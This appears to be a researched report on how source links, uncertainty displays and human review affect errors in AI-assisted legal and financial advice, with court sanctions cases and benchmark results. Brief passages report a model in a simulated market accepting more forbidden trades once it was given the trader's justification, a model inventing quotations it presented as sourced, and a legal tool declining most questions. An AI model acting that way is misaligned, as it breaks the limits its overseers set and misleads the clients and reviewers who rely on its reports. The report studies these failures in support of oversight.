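None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. One reason may be that the uncertainty scores themselves were poor, since models are often overconfident. The questions were also hard to research. One participant who reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident got half of the answers wrong. With 48 people per group, the study could have missed an improvement of a few points.

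The displays differed in how their scores were produced as well as in their level of detail. The whole-answer score was the model's stated confidence, the word scores came from token probabilities, and the step scores came from a separate prompt with a further adjustment. The results therefore apply to these designs. A word-level display might work much better if it flagged verified factual errors instead of improbable wording.

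### Highlights, hedges and quotations

Colour-coded highlighting has improved decisions in at least one case. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) compared AI search with traditional search in two online experiments. People's decisions were equally accurate with either when the model was right, but people relied on the model too much when it was wrong. In the second experiment, highlighting helped them find errors and improved their accuracy without affecting the other outcomes. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, which describes an earlier version of the work, compares the highlighting to a spelling checker's marks.

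The error in that earlier account was an incorrect number, which probably explains much of the difference from the medical study. Readers can settle a doubt about a highlighted number by looking it up, but when scattered words in a medical explanation are shaded red, they can't tell from the shading what question to ask. In legal work, a highlight could mark a doubtful filing deadline or penalty, but there is no single word to highlight when the doubt is about whether a contract term is fair.

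Verbal hedges can also reduce reliance. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) tested them on 404 people who answered medical questions with a fictional AI search engine. First-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…" made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. Villavicencio and colleagues describe this as reduced reliance on wrong answers, and add that impersonal wording was less effective. In legal drafts, readers could confuse a hedge about the model's confidence with one about the law. "The claim is probably out of time" might mean that the courts are divided or that the search found too little, so a tool should state which kind of uncertainty applies.

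Displays that compare quotations with their sources are easier to interpret. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, tested one with 26 creative professionals developing scripts about climate change. In the plain version, the AI's answers included quotations with numbered links. The other version also underlined each quotation in green, yellow or red according to how well it matched its source, and clicking on the quotation opened the document at the quoted passage.

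The underlines led to more hovering, but the evidence that they led to more reading is weak. Average hovers per person rose from 3.5 in the plain version to 21.4 in the underlined one, where 95% of hovers were on the underlines themselves. Total hovers on the numbered links fell from about 90 to 30. The average number of sources each person opened rose from 1.8 to 2.6, but that difference could be due to chance, and the clearest increase was in visits of under 30 seconds. A visit that short may be enough to confirm a quotation, but it is seldom enough to find an exception elsewhere in the document.

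The coloured warnings directed readers' attention to the quotations that needed checking. People who hovered over both weakly and strongly matched quotations did so about four times as often per weakly matched one. Xu and colleagues reviewed all 84 yellow and red quotations by hand and found that 79 were faulty, including 37 that the model had invented. They didn't report a similar review of the green ones.

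Trust also rose, from 4.6 to 5.1 out of 7, and one participant said seeing a 100% score increased their trust. That score meant only that the quoted words appeared in the source. A legal tool with the same display would show 100% for an accurate quotation from a dissent, so its label should read "exact quotation" instead of "100% confidence".

A long memo may contain more warnings than a reviewer has time to follow up. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that ranks doubtful passages, explains each one and suggests possible responses. They compared it with plain confidence cues in a test with 18 people, who had limited time or effort to check a text before passing it on. The tool made checking more efficient and reduced the perceived workload. This approach suits professional review, where the ranking could also depend on how serious a mistake would be.

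The table compares the main designs by who tested them and whether decisions improved:

| Display | Readers | Effect on trust or behaviour | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered links (Ding and colleagues) | 303 online participants | Higher trust, little checking | Not measured |
| References with source previews (Carl and colleagues) | 30 urologists | Higher trust than in ChatGPT | Not isolated from the change of tool |
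| Underlined quotations (Xu and colleagues) | 26 creative professionals | Higher trust, more attention to weak quotations | Not measured |
| Single score for the answer (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 192 graduates, in four groups | Less confidence in own answers | No reliable change |
| Score for each step (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Same study | Fewer clicks and searches | No reliable change |
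| Shaded words (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Same study | More agreement with the model | No reliable change |
| Colour-coded highlighting (Spatharioti and colleagues) | Online participants | Better detection of errors | More accurate |
| "I'm not sure, but…" (*I'm Not Sure, But…*) | 404 people | Less agreement and confidence in the system | Less reliance on wrong answers |

For legal or financial advice, the most promising design probably shows the quoted passage and its surrounding text beside the claim, with a specific warning where a check has failed. A reviewer would know what to do next after reading "These words are not on page 371", but not after reading "62% confident". This recommendation is based mostly on reasoning, because no study in the table tested that combination. All these displays also mark only text in the answer, so no warning would appear if the answer left out an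 exception.

### Would lawyers and accountants behave differently?

A lawyer has more reason to check a citation than someone paid a few dollars to take a survey, since a false one can lead to a fine or a negligence claim. Lawyers also know how to read a judgment. Results from lay readers may therefore overstate how easily a citation would reassure a professional.

The urologists' ratings support this to some extent. They rated ChatGPT's sources far below UroBot's, whereas Ding's participants rated answers with irrelevant links only about a quarter of a point lower out of ten. But the urologists had to look at the sources because their task included assessing them, and the study doesn't show how closely they would look during a busy clinic.

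Experience alone may not be enough to make readers check sources. Of the 26 creative professionals, 17 had worked in their field for more than eight years, and they still opened fewer than three sources each in a 20-minute task. Four said that lack of time had limited their checking. An adviser who bills by the hour or has a filing due that evening faces similar pressure. Mata's lawyer, who was personally answerable for his research, still relied on *Varghese* after failing to find its text. Court cases are a biased sample, though, because they leave out lawyers who looked for a case, couldn't find it and deleted the citation.

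In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers, including doctoral students in law, accounting and finance, use AI for their own research. Answers were hard to check when their sourcing was unclear or they didn't match their sources. ChatGPT and Perplexity sometimes listed sources without citing them at a specific point in the answer, so readers couldn't tell which claims to check against them. No one using Google's Gemini tried its feature for double-checking answers. The participants weren't advising clients, and there were too few of them to compare professions.

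None of these display experiments tested practising lawyers, accountants or compliance staff. A useful experiment would give them realistic memos with a few planted errors, including misdescribed sources and missing exceptions, and vary only the display. It would record which sources they opened, how long they took, and whether their final advice was right. Most of the memos should be free of errors, because people who expect half the answers to be wrong, as in the medical study, may check more carefully than people whose tool has been consistently right for weeks.

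## Human review and professional responsibility

When a model's answer is wrong, courts and clients hold a person responsible, usually whoever signed it. Professional rules therefore rely heavily on human review. The protection this gives depends on how many errors reviewers catch, and hardly anyone has measured that in law or finance.

### What the rules require of the person who signs

The main national guidance on AI for US lawyers is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued in 2024. It is advisory because each state sets its own conduct rules. As Williams explains, it advises lawyers to understand a tool's limits and to check its output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require. They may check less if earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

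That allowance is hard to use. Suppose a lawyer tries a tool on 30 questions and finds no errors. A tool with a 5% error rate would pass this test 21% of the time (0.95³⁰), and one with a 10% error rate would pass 4% of the time. The result also applies only to similar questions. Williams gives the example of a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarize short documents and then uses it to draft arguments from long ones.

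New York's Part 161 took effect on 1 June 2026. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) sets out Part 161's statewide policy that courts should neither ban the use of AI in preparing court papers nor require people to disclose that use. The duty to review is in an optional model rule. Where a judge adopts the rule, anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper must review it carefully and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. Their signature certifies that they did so and that the paper contains no fabricated material.

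This certificate covers only fabrication, so a brief that misdescribed a real case or left out an exception could still comply with it. Other duties cover some of these errors. A signature also certifies that the paper contains no false material statement of fact and no frivolous legal argument, and New York lawyers must tell the court about controlling decisions they know of that go against their client. But they can't disclose a decision that neither they nor the model found, so such omissions fall mainly under the general duty of competence.

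New York's guidance became more detailed in October 2026. The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026) reports that a new court guide tells lawyers to verify every citation and keep a record of having done so. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, include separate guidelines on verification, the responsibilities of managers, and the supervision of vendors and automated systems. Connecticut's judges have gone further, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Everyone who files there must independently verify all citations, authorities and evidence produced by generative AI, or risk sanctions that could end their case.

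In England, the High Court held in *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025) that lawyers have a professional duty to check AI research against authoritative sources before using it, even if someone else did the research. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, has since consulted on whether lawyers need more rules. Its paper *The Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) proposed no further rules for documents that name the legal representative taking professional responsibility for them. The consultation closed on 14 April 2026.

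Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements* reports that the council proposed an exception for trial witness statements, which would require lawyers to declare that they had not used AI to prepare them. The exception makes sense because a reviewer can check a legal argument against the law but can't look up whether a statement reflects what the witness would have said. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), summarizing a Guardian report, describes a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews and asked for a victim statement that would make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal said no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way.

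US and UK financial regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, reminded them in a 2024 notice that its rules on supervision and communications apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. Under US law, investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, whatever software they use to draft advice. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI. It relies on its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and on a regime that makes named senior managers accountable for particular parts of a business.

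Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more specific about review, requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. The high-risk category includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, price life and health insurance, or help courts research and apply the law. A law firm's research tool generally falls outside it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for these high-risk uses until December 2027 at the latest.

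None of these rules sets a minimum share of errors that a review must catch.

### Review as a measurement

Williams describes review using two rates, how often a reviewer accepts correct output and how often they catch faulty output. Both matter, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but makes the tool useless. In Villavicencio and colleagues' medical experiment, people who saw no uncertainty display caught about 48% of the model's errors. They were lay people answering hard questions, so lawyers might do better in their own field.

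How often reviewers catch an error depends on its type. They can look up a fabricated case or compare a quotation with its source because both appear in the answer, but an omission is harder to catch because the answer contains nothing to look up.

If the answer to the airline passenger's question left out section 108(c) of the Bankruptcy Code, a reviewer would have to ask whether any provision extends the time for suing a bankrupt company and then search for one, which is part of the research the model was meant to do.

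A reviewer doesn't always have to redo all of the research. They can read the sections around each cited provision, run each case through a citator, and search for exceptions to the main rule. These steps will find some omissions, but a reviewer who doesn't know the field may still miss an exception in a different statute.

### A worked example: 200 answers, 20 of them wrong

Suppose a firm's reviewers check 200 answers, of which 20 are wrong. Fifteen of the wrong answers contain an error that is visible in the text, and the reviewers catch 70% of these. The other five are wrong because they omit something, and the reviewers catch 10% of those. These rates are invented for illustration.

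| Type of error | Wrong answers | Catch rate | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the text | 15 | 70% | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| Omission | 5 | 10% | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Total | 20 | 55% | 11 | 9 |

The counts include half answers because they are averages over many such batches. If the reviewers correct everything they catch, the error rate falls from 10% to 4.5%. Omissions were a quarter of the original errors but are half of those that remain. Even a perfect check of everything in the text would leave an average of 4.5 wrong answers per batch, all of them omissions.

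The number of errors reviewers miss also depends on the mix of error types. If the 20 wrong answers were split evenly between the two types, the same reviewers would miss 12 of them instead of 9.

Suppose the reviewers also reject 5% of the 180 correct answers, or nine. They then accept 171 correct answers and nine wrong ones, 180 in total. Their 90% acceptance rate happens to equal the tool's true accuracy, so a manager might conclude that the review was working perfectly. Legal aid organisations have been advised to track the share of outputs that reviewers accept first time, but Williams similarly notes that a high share may reflect either a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer.

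### Can checking use up the time saved?

The *verification-value paradox* is the argument that the more work a lawyer hands to AI, the more output they have to verify by hand, so that the net gain is often negligible. The time saved per answer is

*T* − (*p* + *v* + *r* × *T*)

where *T* is the time the research would take without AI, *p* the time spent prompting the model, *v* the time spent checking, and *r* the share of answers the reviewer rejects and researches from scratch.

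Suppose the research takes 60 minutes without AI, prompting takes 5, and checking the text and citations takes 15. The reviewers in the example reject 20 of the 200 answers, so *r* is 10%. The saving is 60 − (5 + 15 + 6) = 34 minutes per answer. Suppose the reviewers also spend 30 minutes on a fresh search for anything the answer left out, and this raises the catch rate for omissions from 10% to 80% and finds the material needed to correct them.

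| Review | Time saved per answer | Time saved on 200 answers | Wrong answers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 minutes | 183 hours | 20 |
| Text and citations | 34 minutes | 113 hours | 9 |
| Text, citations and a fresh search | 4 minutes | 13 hours | 5.5 |

The first stage of review takes 70 hours and removes 11 errors, at about 6 hours per error. The second takes 100 hours and removes another 3.5, at about 29 hours per error. On these assumptions, the paradox doesn't apply to checking what an answer contains, but very nearly does to looking for what is missing.

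Lawyers have always had to read the cases they cite, so much of the checking isn't extra work. The calculation already allows for this, because the 60 minutes of unaided research includes reading the sources. Links to exact passages could make checking faster. If they cut it from 15 minutes to 8, the firm would save another 23 hours, but the links wouldn't shorten the search for omissions.

Another reply is that some work needs less checking. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people with experience of US public defence, which provides lawyers for people who can't afford one. Interviewees saw the most promise in using AI to transcribe and summarize large volumes of digital evidence. They saw a narrower role for it in legal research, which they thought needed strict manual verification. Cheong and colleagues reject the claim that lawyers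 must verify every output by hand, although their interviewees wanted mandatory human verification as a safeguard. Most of the interviewees had never used AI professionally, so their views are mainly expectations. A summary of 300 hours of recorded calls can omit the one call that matters. Less checking is safest when the summary only helps a lawyer decide which recordings to hear first.

A stronger reply is that the paradox compares AI with flawless human work. If lawyers working alone would have got ten of the 200 answers wrong, AI with a check of the text and citations would do about as well and save 113 hours. People do omit things. For example, STARA found 135 provisions that the US Department of Labor's comparison had missed. But most firms don't know their own error rate, so they can't tell whether this reply applies to them.

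A firm may not benefit from the time AI saves. Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI* reports that the New York State Bar Association has told lawyers not to charge clients for that time, or for time spent learning a new tool. Under hourly billing, most of the saving therefore goes to the client. Under a fixed fee, the firm keeps the saving, which gives it more reason to shorten its checks.

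### *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*

Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, sued the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi, over legal fees. According to the *Sanctions Order* of the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, both sides cited cases that didn't exist in their briefs, four by the city and two by Withers. The court noticed when it couldn't find the cases.

The city's lead lawyer was a partner in a Texas firm that had bought AI research software and adopted a policy requiring lawyers to verify its output independently. Most of the professional courses the partner took in 2025 covered AI. The partner still filed the software's citations without checking them. The court also found that the partner knew the software wasn't designed to cover Mississippi law.

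Withers's lead lawyer, who practised alone and had no AI policy, had used a drafting program called First Drafts and hadn't checked its citations either. The lawyer claimed not to have known that AI could invent cases, but the court didn't believe this. Each side's briefs also carried the signature of a local Mississippi lawyer who hadn't reviewed them, so none of the four lawyers whose signatures were on the filings had looked up the cases.

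Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* dates the order to 8 June 2026. The judge fined the city's lead lawyer $3,500 and Withers's lead lawyer $2,500, and barred both from appearing in the district for two years. The two local lawyers had to pay $1,000 each and leave the case. The court had already cancelled the trial, and both clients now had 60 days to find new lawyers.

The city's lead lawyer pointed out that the briefs stated the law correctly, even though the cases they cited were invented. The court considered this irrelevant. The clients still lost their trial date and their lawyers. A fabricated citation can therefore cause harm even when the legal point it supports is right.

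Williams cites *Withers* as evidence that a policy can't replace data on errors, because the firm's policy required verification without stating how much this tool and task needed. The order doesn't really support that explanation. The partner checked nothing, so more precise instructions about how much to check would probably have made no difference. Williams also mentions that the court ordered a lawyer to take a course on AI. That lawyer represented Withers and had never taken one, whereas the partner who ignored the policy had already received training.

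Ordinary checking would have caught the errors. After the court raised the problem, Withers's local lawyer went through every citation in his side's filings and found further misrepresentations, including a fake quotation. The firm had no way to make sure that someone did this check. For example, it could have used software that won't release a brief for filing until someone has opened each cited case.

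A similar policy had failed at a larger firm the year before. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a partner at Butler Snow used ChatGPT in breach of the firm's rules and added invented citations to a motion. ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* reports that the judge removed three lawyers from the case but found that the firm had acted reasonably. These two cases don't show that policies are useless, because the bad citations a policy stops don't appear in court records.

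### Sanctions since *Mata*

Penalties have become heavier since the $5,000 fine in *Mata*. In December 2025, the judge who later decided *Withers* ordered another Mississippi lawyer to pay more than $20,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025). Steptoe reports that five days before *Withers*, the federal appeals court for the western states suspended two immigration lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche*.

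In England, the international firm Pinsent Masons referred itself to the solicitors' regulator in May 2026 over AI errors in a court case, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026). In September a tribunal struck off a foreign lawyer registered in England who had used misleading AI-generated quotations and citations while defending an earlier disciplinary case, according to Rose (2026) in *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*. *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations* (Dino, 2026) reports that the tribunal cited a repeated failure to verify.

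Courts differ on how to treat lawyers who sign a colleague's work. In a Delaware federal case, a local lawyer received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found all three lawyers had broken conduct rules but imposed the $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. The local lawyers in *Withers* also took responsibility, but they were fined and had to leave the case.

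It isn't clear how well sanctions deter lawyers from citing invented authorities. Withers's lead lawyer apologised in court on 20 January 2026, then filed two papers with invented authorities in a bankruptcy case that March. England's Crown Prosecution Service has also cited invented authorities more than once. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that the judges called the latest one "unsatisfactory" but found that it didn't affect the outcome. But these are only two repeat offenders, and deterrence may explain part of the fall in recorded cases during 2026.

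### Prescribing review without knowing the error rates

Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, analysed the rules, policies and guidance on AI that apply in the state's courts. The main finding is that these documents call for evidence nobody has, such as error rates for particular tasks, and rely instead on procedures such as training, checklists and human review.

The state bar's committee on AI and emerging technologies questioned whether lawyers can supervise a tool they don't understand, but still told them to vet tools for reliability. A report on access to justice directs legal aid organisations to establish their own error rates, although they have little money or expertise to do so. The court system's approval of a tool for its own staff means only that the tool is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular task.

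Williams contrasts this with *technology-assisted review*, in which software sorts large collections of documents to find those relevant to a lawsuit. Lawyers can check a sample by hand and estimate what share of the relevant documents the software found. US courts have accepted this method for over a decade. Williams argues that the same statistics don't work for a generated memo, because it is a unique document and a court may not tolerate even one fabricated case.

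The argument is convincing about a single memo, but it goes too far if it means that statistics are useless. Although a firm can't calculate whether a given memo is right, it can research 100 past memos again to estimate how often its tool omits a governing rule. Williams must accept this, having called for failure rates by task in the same paper.

A lawyer also does not need to know the error rate to look up every citation, and doing so would have caught the fabrications in *Mata* and *Withers*. Error rates matter when lawyers must decide where to spend limited time. In the 200-answer example, they determine whether a fresh search takes 29 hours per error caught or far more.

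### Organising the review

The legal studies Williams surveys measure the performance of AI tools but not how well reviewers catch the tools' errors. None of the arrangements below therefore has a measured effect on errors in legal or financial advice, and the case for each rests mostly on reasoning.

**Reviewing by risk** means spending the most time on answers where a mistake would do the most damage or be hardest to spot. Suppose 50 of the 200 answers concern deadlines or rules with many exceptions, and these contain three of the five omissions. A fresh search on those 50 takes 25 hours and catches about 2.1 more errors, or 12 hours per error instead of 29. The gain depends on choosing the right 50. Signs of higher risk include a short deadline, a recently amended statute, or a client whose facts fit no standard case. A model's stated confidence is a poor guide because it can be high even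 when the model has missed a recent change in the law.

**Researching the question before reading the model's answer** should help reviewers catch omissions, because the answer hasn't yet shaped their thinking. Williams notes that the New York City Bar Association advises lawyers to supplement AI research with human research, but doesn't specify which should come first. The nearest evidence on sequence comes from a test of models rather than people. In Luo and colleagues' simulated stock market, Claude Fable accepted more forbidden orders after reading the trader's explanation than when it judged the order without one.

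Independent research uses up most of the time that AI saves, so few firms could do it for every question. A reviewer can instead spend five minutes listing the rules, exceptions and deadlines that a good answer should cover, and then compare the list with the answer. If "exceptions for bankruptcy" is on the list but not in the answer, the reviewer knows what to search for. This method works only for omissions that the reviewer can anticipate.

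**A second review of a sample** helps estimate how many errors the first review missed. In the example, the first reviewers accepted 180 answers, nine of which were wrong. A second reviewer who checked ten of these at random, thoroughly enough to catch any error, would still have a 59% chance of finding none. With 40 answers, the chance would be about 10%. Finding no errors in a few files is therefore very weak evidence that a firm's review works.

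A firm can measure its catch rate more directly by planting known errors, including omissions, in some drafts and counting how many the reviewers find. It would have to withdraw those drafts before they reached a client. If reviewers caught 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimate would be 70%, with a 95% range of roughly 46% to 88%. Repeating the exercise would narrow the range.

Naming one responsible person should stop each reviewer from assuming that another has done the work. In *Withers*, though, every signatory was legally responsible and nobody checked. One of the local lawyers, without reading the filings, had let the city's lead lawyer add their signature to them. The person named needs the draft, its sources and enough time before the deadline, and should record which citations they opened.

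**Keeping a record** means saving the question, the date, the model and its version, the passages it received, the results of any automatic checks, and the reviewer's changes. Recording the version has limits, because a model's behaviour can change even under the same version name. Williams cites a New York judge who concluded that records of this kind, such as draft histories and prompt logs, are the only evidence of AI use that courts can currently get. A record doesn't prevent the first error, but it can limit the damage. If a reviewer discovers that the model has been applying a repealed exemption, the firm can find every other client who received the same advice.

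## Whether evidence-linked answers reduce errors

Links to sources could reduce errors in two ways. A model may write a better answer because it has the governing text in its input, and a reader may catch mistakes by opening the cited passages. Tests that grade a model's output can measure only the first effect. Measuring the second takes a trial in which some people receive answers with links to evidence, others receive answers without them, and graders compare the finished work. Even such a trial wouldn't show whether clients suffer less harm, because an error in a memo may never affect what anyone does.

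Researchers have graded AI answers many times, but they have graded the work people do with those answers only a few times. Most evidence of harm comes from incidents that happened to be discovered.

### Legal research tools in 2024

The best-known study of these tools' output is *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), which Stanford HAI summarised. Magesh, Surani and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to GPT-4 and to three commercial tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search legal databases. They registered the questions in advance, so they could not drop any that gave inconvenient results, and reviewed the answers by hand.

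They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. They classed it as incomplete if it didn't address the question or stated facts without citing anything.

| Tool | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | More than 1 in 6 | About 18% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | One third | About 25% |
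| Ask Practical Law AI (first version of the paper) | 18% | More than 1 in 6 | 62% |

The paper reports overall hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for the three tools, all lower than GPT-4's. This supports the view that searching legal sources reduces hallucinations, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search, because the products also had their own instructions, databases and filters.

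Refusals also make Ask Practical Law AI's overall hallucination rate misleadingly low. The system answered only about 38% of the questions, and roughly half of those answers contained a hallucination. Among the questions each system answered, its hallucination rate was similar to GPT-4's and more than twice that of Lexis+ AI, according to LawNext, a legal technology news site.

Some of the errors came with working links. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) repeats an example in which Lexis+ AI described the rule in *Arturo D.* as good law, citing the decision that had overruled it. A lawyer who opened the link would have found the mistake. In another example, the researchers asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and the tool cited a real case by a different judge.

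The 17% to 33% range isn't an error rate for everyday research, because the team wrote its questions, including the one about Judge Wilgarten, to find weaknesses. But the definition of hallucination probably misses many omissions, since an answer that left out an exception would count only if the omission made one of its statements false.

### The dispute over which products were tested

The first version of the paper, in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI. Practical Law is a collection of guides, templates and checklists. Thomson Reuters's tool for general legal research was Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, which the researchers had requested access to three times without getting it. Thomson Reuters objected that they had used Practical Law for a purpose it wasn't designed for. A law firm's knowledge officer then asked the Westlaw tool the question about Justice Ginsburg's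 supposed dissent, and it correctly replied that she hadn't dissented.

Thomson Reuters was right about the comparison, and soon afterwards it gave the researchers access to the right product, its Westlaw tool. The company's accuracy score rose from 18% to 42%, but the Westlaw tool also hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two tools.

LexisNexis said that the researchers had never contacted it and that its own analysis showed a much lower rate of hallucination. It also stood by its promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations". LexisNexis was promising that a linked source exists, while Magesh and colleagues also checked whether the source supported the answer. The *Arturo D.* answer is consistent with the promise because its linked source exists, even though that source does not support the answer.

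The products have changed a great deal since then. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool in April 2024 and another assistant, Protégé, in January 2025. Thomson Reuters launched CoCounsel Legal in August 2025. LLRX therefore advises caution in applying the results to current products. Later evidence isn't entirely reassuring, since both companies' fifty-state survey tools did poorly on LaborBench.

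Thomson Reuters now has its own benchmark. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes experienced attorneys reviewing CoCounsel's performance on 50 complex tasks. These tasks are more realistic than short questions, but Alexander is the company's vice president for CoCounsel's reliability, and a vendor's test can't replace one by outsiders.

### Giving a model the statute

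Running the same model on the same questions with and without source text is a cleaner way to measure the text's effect. *GRACE* (Xu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) did this with Canadian federal legislation. In a typical question, an embassy buys a house in Ottawa for its diplomats, and a citizens' group argues that the purchase breaks a law against non-Canadians buying homes. The embassy wins because section 4(4) of that law exempts foreign states that buy property for diplomatic use.

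They tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and a version they had trained on similar questions. Each answered 195 questions, once with the Act in its input and once without:

| Model | Act supplied? | Relevant sections cited | Quotations that couldn't be traced to the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Yes | 78.1% | 19.5% |
| Trained | No | 16.5% | 83.2% |
| Untrained | Yes | 57.9% | 21.1% |
| Untrained | No | 9.8% | 96.7% |

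Only the text changed between the rows in each pair, so it almost certainly caused the difference. Without a statute, the trained model still wrote fluent legal prose with 1.4 quotations per answer, but most of those quotations were untraceable.

The effect won't be the same size in a commercial product. A model with 4 billion parameters stores far less law than a leading one, so having the Act's text helps it more. The team had also trained the small model only on examples that included the text. They gave it the correct Act, whereas a real system has to search for the Act and may not find it.

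The scores measure citations and quotations, not whether the legal conclusion was right. Sections counted as "relevant" if a reference answer written by another model cited them, and the planned review by a Canadian legal expert wasn't finished in time. Even so, the trained model left out more than a fifth of the relevant sections when it had been given the whole text, so better search can't fix those omissions.

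Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBAM*, graded whole legal opinions on 81 practice cases for the German state examination in public law. On average, the facts of a case run to about 920 words and cite four legal provisions, while the reference solution runs to about 7,100 words and cites 52. A candidate therefore has to identify most of the governing law without being given it. Three AI judges scored each opinion from 0 to 100 against the reference solution, and 32 AI models working without search scored between 5 and 76.

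The researchers then gave seven of the models statutes found by eight search set-ups. The best set-up improved scores by at most 4.1 points, and three of the seven models didn't improve significantly with any set-up. Poor search explains part of this, because even with 50 results, the most successful set-up found only 24% of the provisions the solutions cited.

Every model improved when it was given the provisions cited in the reference solution instead of having to search for them, but only by two to six points. Those provisions covered 91% of what was needed, so most of the difficulty evidently lay in other tasks, such as spotting the issues and applying the rules to the facts.

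Models that were better at reciting German statutes from memory also wrote better legal opinions, with a correlation of 0.92. Larger and better-trained models tend to do well at both, so memorising statutes may not be what improves the opinions.

The two studies can be reconciled despite their different numbers. Accurate quotation depends almost entirely on having the text, so supplying it to a small model greatly improves accuracy. The quality of an opinion also depends on reasoning, and stronger models already know much of the law. A system that retrieves section 108(c) of the Bankruptcy Code for the airline passenger's lawyer will probably quote it correctly, but it could still be wrong about whether the section covers the Montreal Convention's two-year limit.

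### Better sources, similar answers

*VLAIR*, published in October 2025 by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, found much the same pattern in commercial products. Vals AI put 200 US legal research questions from law firms to ChatGPT and three specialised tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). Lawyers at a US firm answered the same questions without generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who or what had written them.

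The legal tools and ChatGPT both averaged 80% for accuracy, but the legal tools scored six points higher on the quality of their cited sources. ChatGPT searched the web by default, so this compares specialised legal databases with the open web, not evidence-linked answers with unsupported ones. It suggests that a better collection of sources improves the citations more than the answers. Better citations are still useful, because a reader can check a good source faster than a poor one.

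The lawyers scored 69% overall, while the AI products scored between 74% and 78%. Vals AI attributes some of the gap to the lawyers' shorter answers, which left out elements that the graders were looking for. The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, mainly where the work called for context or judgment. Every participant except ChatGPT did significantly worse on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

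Vals AI's published results may make legal tools look better than they are, because vendors can withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Vals AI also has a customer relationship with one or more of the companies it tested.

In finance, the nearest equivalent is Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2*, which tests whether models can do an entry-level analyst's work on company filings. The models can search filings and the web and use a calculator. Graders mark some facts in each question as essential, and an answer that gets any of them wrong scores zero. In June 2026 the best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 58%. No model got every detail right on more than 46% of questions. Top scores were above 70% for summarising filings, but no model exceeded 23% on building financial models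 or analysing past acquisitions.

One published answer shows the limits of both sourcing and grading. The question was whether Centene, a US health insurer, owed its policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025. Insurers owe rebates when they spend too small a share of premiums on medical care. The model calculated that Centene's overall share was above the threshold in both years, but added that some of its local plans had paid rebates, including $87.5 million in Missouri. The answer lost marks for not stating that Centene owed nothing, though it was arguably better than the marking scheme, because US law applies the test state by state.

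The same answer listed two annual reports and a news article at the end but didn't link any figure to a page, so it wasn't an evidence-linked answer. A reviewer would have had to search both reports to check it.

An AI agent's accuracy on financial questions seems to depend a good deal on its data source. A-Team Insight describes a test by Daloopa in which three AI agents used either the public web or a structured database. Accuracy rose to about 90% with the database, a gain of up to 71 percentage points. As with the Canadian statutes, the test compares the same agent using different sources, which is the right design. But Daloopa sells structured financial data, so its test may favour questions that its product can answer.

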